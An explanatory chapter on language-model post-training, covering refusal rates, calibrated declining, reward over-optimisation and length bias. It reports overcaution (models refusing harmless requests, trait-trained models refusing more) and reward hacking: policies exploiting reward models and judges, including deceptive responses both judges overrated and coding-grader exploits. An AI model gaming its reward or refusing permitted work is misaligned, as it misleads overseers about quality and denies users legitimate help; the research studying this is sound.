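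The human check matters because the arena's judge and the reward model used in training were both trained on the same human labels. If both scored responses wrongly in the same way, training would raise the arena rating without producing responses that people like more. The check makes a large error of this kind unlikely for the comparison with GLM 5.2, but it does not validate the whole rating scale.

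SFT accounts for a good part of Beam's rating. Successive versions of the SFT data raised the starting model's rating from roughly 800 to 907, which corresponds to an increase in its expected win rate against GLM 5.2 from about 24% to 37%. Reinforcement learning and the later merging of Beam's two copies then added about 137 points. This is only slightly more than the gain from improving the SFT data, and the comparison excludes any gains from the first version of SFT.

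### Training on beneficial traits

Most of these gains are on requests similar to those in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding good conduct also improves behavior in quite different situations. They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one kind of engineering conversation, for example, a careful response would recommend rolling out a risky firmware update in stages.

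The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. The first, the baseline, used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the second, they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. The second model scored 0.61 on new conversations of this type, compared with 0.41 for the baseline.

It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking and health advice, among other topics. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

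#### What the controls rule out

The gains came from the reward rather than from the variety added by the new conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven.

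Overlap between the training topics and the tests doesn't explain the results either. A model trained on trait conversations that excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations. Another model, trained only on health conversations, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On one of these, which uses coding problems the model can't solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote in their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog that this transfer from health to other fields had initially surprised them.

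#### What remains uncertain

The published error bars reflect variation between sampled responses, not between training runs, and two runs with identical data can produce somewhat different models. Some of the difference between the trait model and the baseline may therefore be chance. For example, the trait model scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with the baseline's 23.4%, and it is hard to see why conversations about honesty would have this effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the separately trained versions also improved on most tests.

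The 53 evaluations are also not independent. Across OpenAI's models, scores on the trait conversations had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on an internal factuality test, so some of the evaluations measure much the same thing as the training data. The gains were smaller on evaluations based on real user traffic, where the trait model did better on 14 of 16, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

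The trait model also refused more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is sometimes right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Counting only prompts that both models answered, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so more frequent refusal can't explain all of the improvement. However, this comparison leaves out the prompts where refusals may have mattered most.

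The trait model was harder to prompt into bad behavior. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, but lowered the trait model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also harmed the trait model less than the comparison model, but the comparison model in that test had no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

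### Accuracy and knowing when to decline

A model can become more accurate by learning more facts or by giving fewer answers that it can't support. Reinforcement learning on conversation mostly affects how often the model gives unsupported answers, and a badly designed reward makes them more frequent.

Human comparisons can favour confident errors. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work. One response was an admission of ignorance, and the other was fluent and detailed but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong answer. It chose correctly on 86% of the pairs in this test, but its three most confident mistakes were all of this kind.

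#### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, even when answers are checked against known facts. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while declining to answer gets 0.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to one question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two decline to answer. The table shows the GRPO advantages, not divided by the standard deviation, under the right-or-wrong reward and under the reward Reflection used, which gives 0.5 for declining.

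| Response | Number | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, 0.5 for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +0.75 | +0.625 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| Declines | 2 | −0.25 | +0.125 |
| Average of the six answers | | +0.08 | −0.04 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, training makes the model more likely to answer and less likely to decline, even though four of the six answers are wrong. When declining earns a reward of 0.5, training makes the model more likely to decline. If four of the six answers had been right, their average reward would have been 0.67, above the 0.5 for declining, and training would have favoured answering.

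The resulting threshold of 50% confidence is reasonable for trivia but low for a question about drug doses, where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. For such questions, a developer could raise the threshold to 90% by setting the reward for declining to 0.9.

#### How Reflection trained Beam to decline

Reflection generated short questions from documents in Beam's pre-training data, such as who invented "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler, a Texas newspaperman). It removed questions that were ambiguous, out of date or based on a false premise. Beam had to answer the remaining questions from memory.

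The SFT examples that first taught Beam to decline questions came from an earlier version of Beam, which answered each question 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort. Reflection used the questions this version never answered correctly as examples of when to decline, and the questions it never got wrong as examples of when to answer. Examples from another company's model would have taught Beam the limits of that model's knowledge instead of Beam's own.

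Reflection first tried a reward with five levels, which also distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection therefore went back to three levels and counted a hedged answer as declining, partly so that Beam would not start declining in other conversations, where a tentative answer is often more useful than none.

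As training went on, Beam gave fewer wrong answers to new questions. Its accuracy on questions it could already answer correctly stayed roughly the same, so it had not simply learned to decline everything.

Training also reduced a side effect of longer reasoning. Of the questions Beam declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterward. A plausible explanation is that extra reasoning gives a model more opportunity to arrive at a guess, and that the reward penalized such guesses.

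This training did not teach Beam new facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, it scored 41.8%, compared with 53.7% for the much larger Kimi K3. On AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, it scored 10.8, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (6.6) but behind GLM 5.3 (22.6).

The hallucination rate, a common measure, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 40 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines 30 has a rate of 50%. The rate should be interpreted with care because a model that declines every question scores zero. Reflection therefore reports accuracy separately from how often a model declines to answer.

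### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A safety-trained model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Evaluators measure both failures because a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is careful or unhelpful.

Al Hasan and Biswas did this for 21 open-weight models, most of them fairly old, and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). The table gives results for four of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

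| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Many unnecessary refusals were reactions to a topic or a word. Llama-3-8B refused to help plan a website for debating free speech. It also refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might be discriminatory.

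#### Threshold and discrimination

A model can refuse more harmful requests by becoming stricter about everything, but it will then refuse more harmless ones too. This trade-off is consistent with the lack of correlation between models, because some models are better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Signal detection theory separates these effects, and *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

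d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes better between harmful and harmless requests. A lower c means that it refuses more readily overall.

These measures help show how reinforcement learning changed Beam. In Reflection's tests, the finished model refused 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Refusals include pivots, where the model helps with something other than the request, such as finding support services. Reflection also reports the relative change at each stage of training, which can be used to estimate the rates for earlier stages.

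| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 86% | 83% | 2.0 | −0.06 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% | 2.1 | −0.41 |
| After merging | 88.9% | 81.5% | 2.1 | −0.16 |

By these estimates, reinforcement learning made the model much stricter but barely better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Merging the two copies then removed most of the added strictness. The same pattern appeared in Reflection's earlier training rounds.

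The mix of training tasks probably contributed. It had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and a correct decision earned the same reward for both. If a request looked equally typical of both kinds, refusing it would have been right five times out of six. However, Reflection removed tasks that the SFT model already handled reliably, so the actual incentive may have been different.

Model size seems to have more effect on how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. When Reflection increased its safety-trained model from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe, unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7%, while the score on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%.

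#### Where Beam refuses

The averages combine easy and difficult cases. Reflection's human-written test sorts requests into four levels:

| Type of request | Beam's correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 87.7% answered |
| Sensitive but permissible | 70.8% answered |
| Harmful, with an ambiguous or innocent framing | 83.4% refused |
| Clearly harmful | 94.7% refused |

Beam fails to answer more than a quarter of the sensitive requests that Reflection's policy permits. These prompts all concern subjects such as weapons, self-harm and fraud, so ordinary users would encounter this problem much less often. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, Beam refused 2.3% and pivoted on 1.1%. Twelve other open-weight models refused between 1.7% and 4.3%. Some of those prompts may be harmful, so the ideal refusal rate is not zero.

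#### Closed models and separate filters

The choice of test affects the results for closed models just as strongly. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for six of them, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, an older set of harmless prompts with alarming words, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer set designed to be harder. A nearly perfect score on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles less obvious cases. On harmful prompts, the models refused 59.7% to 98.4%.

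Some refusals come from a separate classifier that some providers run, which can block a request before the model finishes answering. On the hard version of OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests, this classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused about three quarters of the unnecessary refusals, and changing the reward used to train the model would not remove those refusals.

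## When the reward rises and quality falls

Early in a run, reward and quality often rise together. Later the policy starts to exploit its reward, which keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

When a reward model overrates a response, it does more damage than when it underrates one, because the policy learns to write overrated responses more often and underrated ones less often. Optimisation is therefore partly a search for overrated responses, which become easier to find as the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

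### How one error takes over

This example adds a fourth response, D, to the earlier three, which had rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model writes D once in a thousand times. D has a true quality of 0, but the reward model gives it 4. The other three scores are correct. The table shows the ideal policy at three values of β.

| | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
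| Share of response D | 0.1% | 1.9% | 18% | 94% |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 1.40 | 2.17 | 3.87 |
| Average true quality | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.52 | 6.32 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts probability from the worst response to the best one, and quality doubles. Then response D displaces all the others. A developer who tracked only the reward would choose the policy in the last column, where the reward is highest.

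Overestimating a response's reward by ε multiplies its odds by exp(ε/β). An error of half a point multiplies them by about 150 at β = 0.1, and by about 70 billion at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a flawed one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

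During training, a policy approaches the ideal one gradually, and rare behaviours spread slowly at first. Average response quality can therefore improve for a long time before an exploit becomes common enough to lower it.

### The scaling laws of 2022

Tracking true quality throughout a run would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard, in place of human labellers. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

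Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy reward model. Roughly, a measures how much each step away from the starting policy helps, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the benefit. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses it at e times the peak distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

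Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful under more optimization. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

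The design treats the gold model's labels as correct, so the curves measure how far a proxy departs from those labels but leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for policies that can actively manipulate the scorer, which theirs could not.

### How much optimisation the data can support

DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The scores implied by the policy also contain errors that training can exploit.

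The 2022 work gave no clear rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Their theory and experiments suggest that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

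√ min( log M, K )

where K is the KL budget, the divergence the developer allows. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons, a larger budget adds no attainable gain and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the gain slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Each doubling of the data would justify about 0.7 nats more divergence. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close for that experiment to distinguish them. The experiment does clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and a reweighting of stored responses, and they propose testing human labels and actual policy training next.

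### Stronger penalties and earlier stopping

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, raising β to prevent the fall in quality had the same effect as ending the run early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, and a larger penalty made the policy stop sooner. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to training settings.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that, on coding tasks, a policy trained without any restraint exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of responses. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit but also removed most of the benefit of training, leaving accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method, which penalises only outputs that the starting model would rarely produce in its default persona, suppressed the exploit and kept the gains in accuracy.

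Stopping training early takes fewer resources than either, but developers need a measure other than the reward to tell when quality has peaked.

### Ensembles and stronger judges

If one reward model overrates a response, others may not. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported that conservative combinations eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling and in PPO with a suitable KL penalty.

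Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles gave less complete protection. The ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from separate pre-training runs, but some exploits worked on every member. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, this is because averaging does not remove errors that all the members share. If the labelers preferred confident mistakes to admissions of ignorance, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to score the mistakes higher.

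A stronger judge is another option. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. Some of these judges scored responses without reasoning first. Larger judges of this kind delayed the decline in gold scores and allowed a higher peak, but every policy trained with them eventually exploited its judge. Neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented this. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving their scores from both the training judge and the gold judge, but they did so with deceptive responses that both judges overrated.

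One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This is a problem for the gold-model design as well as for training. A high gold score is good evidence of quality only if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the gold model's errors, so someone still has to read the responses.

### Penalties that change during training

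In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked over-optimisation in two open-ended tasks and tested Dynalize, a remedy that looks for exploits during training.

In the first task, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The prompts came from 10,000 private conversation samples, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The outside measure was MindEval, in which an AI judge rates whole conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. In the second task, the policy wrote short stories for 12,414 prompts from LitBench, a public collection with its own reward model trained on human preferences. The outside measure was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100.

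Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was trained twice for each task, once with only the reward model and once with added penalties. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step.

| Task and reward | Best outside score | Outside score at step 200 | Reward-model score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
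| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the run with the higher reward produced the worse responses. Stopping the counselling run at its peak would have avoided a 0.32-point drop, but even that checkpoint scored below the final model trained with penalties. Early stopping avoids the decline but forgoes any further improvement a better reward could have produced. Both penalised runs also finished somewhat below their best scores, so the penalties did not eliminate the decline.

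#### What the policies learned

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Replies also grew longer, and many ended with a question offering two options. Almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt asked for. Some habits spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. When writing stories, the model named the Reddit forum the prompts came from in 1% of its reasoning at first and later in 59%.

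None of this necessarily hurts an individual reply, since a counsellor may well start with "Okay". The harm comes from repetition, which a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect. At the end of training, the policy trained only on the reward model and the penalised policy differed most on MindEval in how natural and free of formulas their replies sounded, scoring 2.52 and 3.66 respectively.

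#### How the penalties work

Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses with positive advantages, because training is about to reinforce those responses. If it finds the same habit in responses to at least two prompts, it writes a description of the habit that a judge can check against a single response. One counselling penalty, for example, covers replies with two or more separate questions. A second pass discards any proposal that overlaps with an existing penalty, and each round adds at most one penalty.

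A smaller model then checks every new rollout against the whole list. The reward becomes

r(x, y) = reward-model score − 0.5 · (number of penalties triggered)

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a half-point gap means that 62% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response, so one penalty can reverse a mild preference but not a strong one. The program drops a penalty once no sampled rollout triggers it. Over 200 steps, the method found 20 habits in counselling and 15 in stories. Common habits became rarer but didn't disappear, while several rare ones vanished within a few steps.

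GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have favoured the penalised runs. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and both still put the penalised run clearly ahead. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, though all three could share a flaw. The method also can't penalise a habit until it is visible in the rollouts.

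#### Longer conversations

A reward model that sees several replies might detect that they all start with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore had the policy generate up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and averaged the reward model's scores for them. The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept increasing.

The longer conversations gave the reward model more context but didn't change which kinds of replies it had been trained to score highly. Several of the same habits returned, including asking multiple questions at once and offering a list of answers to choose from. The reward was still an average of scores for individual replies rather than a score for how the conversation turned out, so this experiment doesn't test the outcome-based rewards used in some multi-turn methods.

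### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues also used the list of habits to try to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with one response that showed none of the habits and one that showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original, and the policy trained against it followed the same pattern of improvement and decline.

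They conclude that the policy found new weaknesses once the old ones were gone, and describe the habits in the second run as mostly different, but the two lists overlap more than this suggests. Both include stacked questions, under the same name, as well as long restatements of the patient's words, over-explained clinical reasons and multiple-choice questions. Retraining seems to have left some known biases partly in place and failed to prevent new ones. One likely reason is that every preferred response in the new pairs also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new data passed on many of that model's other preferences.

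Retraining the reward model repeatedly on fresh responses works better than correcting it once. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score is b · d · log k higher than after a single round of the same total distance. Three rounds add 1.1 · b · d, and nine add twice that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with a simulated gold model and found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice because the policy didn't carry over habits from earlier rounds, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

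### The goblins in GPT-5

Some of these habits reach the public, as flattery did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a less harmful case in unusual detail, describing how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4, when OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose. One of them, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the word was almost 80 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

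Instructions to be playful could explain part of that difference. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards used in training, comparing responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for responses containing either word.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as the model mentioned creatures more often under those instructions, its mentions without them rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit had evidently carried over, as Beam's needless questions did. Supervised fine-tuning probably strengthened it, because developers reuse a model's rollouts as examples for later training. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy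 personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did.

#### What the case establishes about causation

Comparing responses to the same task rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that some tasks called for goblins and also happened to earn high rewards. It doesn't show that the reward model responded to the word "goblin" itself, because responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. This makes little difference to the spread of the habit, since training reinforces whatever accompanies a high score.

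It is less certain that the reward caused the habit. The 76.2% figure counts datasets and does not measure how large the advantage was. OpenAI also does not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would be a direct test. The timing, the concentration in one personality and the parallel rise elsewhere still make the reward a convincing main cause. The contribution of the fine-tuning loop is harder to judge because GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the problem, so the original reward may also have affected that model directly.

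OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. It was too late to change the training for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI gave its coding tool Codex a written instruction instead. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant. An instruction like this hides a known habit without changing the model's weights, and it can't cover a habit that nobody has noticed.

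### Beam's three recipes

Reflection tried three versions of its conversational training for Beam. In the first, Beam's rating in the private arena peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The second used stronger judges and better anchor responses, and the rating levelled off early instead of collapsing. For the third, Reflection fixed the exploits it had found, and the rating rose until the end of the run.

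The move from collapse to plateau fits the finding that stronger judges delay exploitation. But the anchors changed at the same time, and weak anchors alone can stall training, so the three versions don't show how much each remedy contributed. The last run was fairly short, so its steady rise doesn't prove that the model wouldn't have exploited the reward with much more optimisation.

Reflection calls human judgements its main defence against over-optimisation, because only fresh labels on the trained policy's own responses can reliably reveal that the reward no longer tracks human preference. The 200 to 300 prompts in each round of labelling would hardly improve a reward model through their number alone, according to the logarithmic rule of Aouad and colleagues. The labels are valuable because they cover the policy's latest responses, including any new exploit that has become common. However,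 a sample of 300 responses has only about a one-in-four chance of containing an exploit that appears in one response in a thousand.

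## Length, formatting and variety of responses

The goblins were peculiar to one company's models. A much more common result of training on preferences is that answers get longer.

### How a preference for length reaches the policy

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this growth in length through each stage of RLHF, using 7-billion-parameter models and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations for which a model wrote a better and a deliberately worse response. They used AI judges in place of people to measure win rates.

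| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against SFT: PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
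| Wins against SFT: PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins against SFT: longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

In the training pairs, the longer response was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models trained on them produced scores that correlated strongly with length. The models learned little from most pairs. When they made a confident prediction, they usually favoured the longer response, and most of their confident mistakes also came from favouring the longer response.

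Reinforcement learning then magnifies the preference for longer responses again. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.7% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.23. With the β of 0.04 used in these experiments, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the longer response by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

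r(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

This reward is highest when a response is L tokens long, with L set between 120 and 250. Training on it reproduced most of the measured gain over SFT.

The AI judges' bias toward long answers probably explains only part of this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT responses was longer on average than the responses from length-only training but won less often. Length-only training also did worse on these datasets without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. The WebGPT reward model was weak, predicting only 61.5% of held-out choices, so a better one might beat the length formula more clearly.

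### When a longer answer is better

The preference for longer responses is partly reasonable. Mentioning the two earlier failures makes a message to the landlord longer, but also more likely to work. Beam's raters gave most weight to coverage while the model was weak and more to focus once it had improved, which suggests that extra length helps most when a response would otherwise leave something out.

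Average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) by DatologyAI, a data-curation company. The company tested whether extra text makes small vision-language models more accurate. Wordiness without reasoning steps didn't improve accuracy in any area. Longer answers with step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than concise ones in four of eight areas for 2-billion-parameter models, but in only one for 4-billion-parameter models.

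Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284 tokens per answer with 70.4% accuracy, while the company's own model of that size averaged about 30 tokens with 69.1% accuracy. These questions have definite answers, so the results are weak evidence about advice or explanations, where the user may want the detail.

### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval, a common chat benchmark, has an AI judge compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long responses. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

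P(model wins) = σ( quality gap + φ · tanh(length gap / s) + difficulty )

Here φ is the strength of the length effect, s is the standard deviation of the length gap, and the last term allows for differences between instructions. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. Setting the length gap to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a model wins 65% of comparisons against a baseline, its responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.8. If we ignore differences between instructions, length contributes 0.61 of the 0.62 log-odds, so the corrected win rate is about 50%.

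When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be brief or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena rankings, which are based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this improvement narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the voters may also like long answers. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the length-controlled rankings, which suggests that some had learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers.

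Length-controlled win rates only partly correct for length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The method can also overcorrect by taking credit away from a model whose longer responses win because they cover more of the request.

Developers can adjust a reward model's scores in a similar way, by estimating how much of the score length alone predicts and subtracting it:

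corrected score = r(x, y) − f(length of y)

DatologyAI cites 2024 work by Huang and colleagues in which removing the effect of length in this way raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points.

Another option is to balance the preference data by length before training the reward model. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. On Stack, the resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy. The method failed on WebGPT, where the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

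A developer can also put the correction in the training reward, as Reflection did with Beam's length penalty. The penalty covered only the final answer, and reasoning effort was penalized separately, so the model could still think at length before giving a short reply. If the judge scores every response in a group the same, dividing by the standard deviation would scale even a tiny length penalty up to full strength, so the penalty's weight matters less than it seems.

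In their role-play training, Cao and colleagues multiply the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. A response that wins its comparison receives a reward proportional to the length of the shortest winner divided by its own length. If the winners have 100 and 200 words, the longer one earns half as much. Losing responses get no adjustment, so the policy can't raise a bad answer's score by shortening it.

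### Formatting and stock phrases

Headings and bullet points can raise scores in the same way. According to Dubois and colleagues, the agreement between AI judges and people often comes partly from superficial cues such as length and lists. The hard pairs in RM-Bench showed a similar weakness in reward models.

An evaluator can extend the regression for length to formatting by adding a term for the difference in the number of bullet points. This term must be zero when the numbers are equal and change sign when the two models swap places. Penalizing every bullet point during training would be too crude, because it would also penalize the numbered steps of a recipe. Reflection therefore targeted only unnecessary markdown in Beam, and its definition of clarity for annotators required a response to be easy to follow "without excessive formatting".

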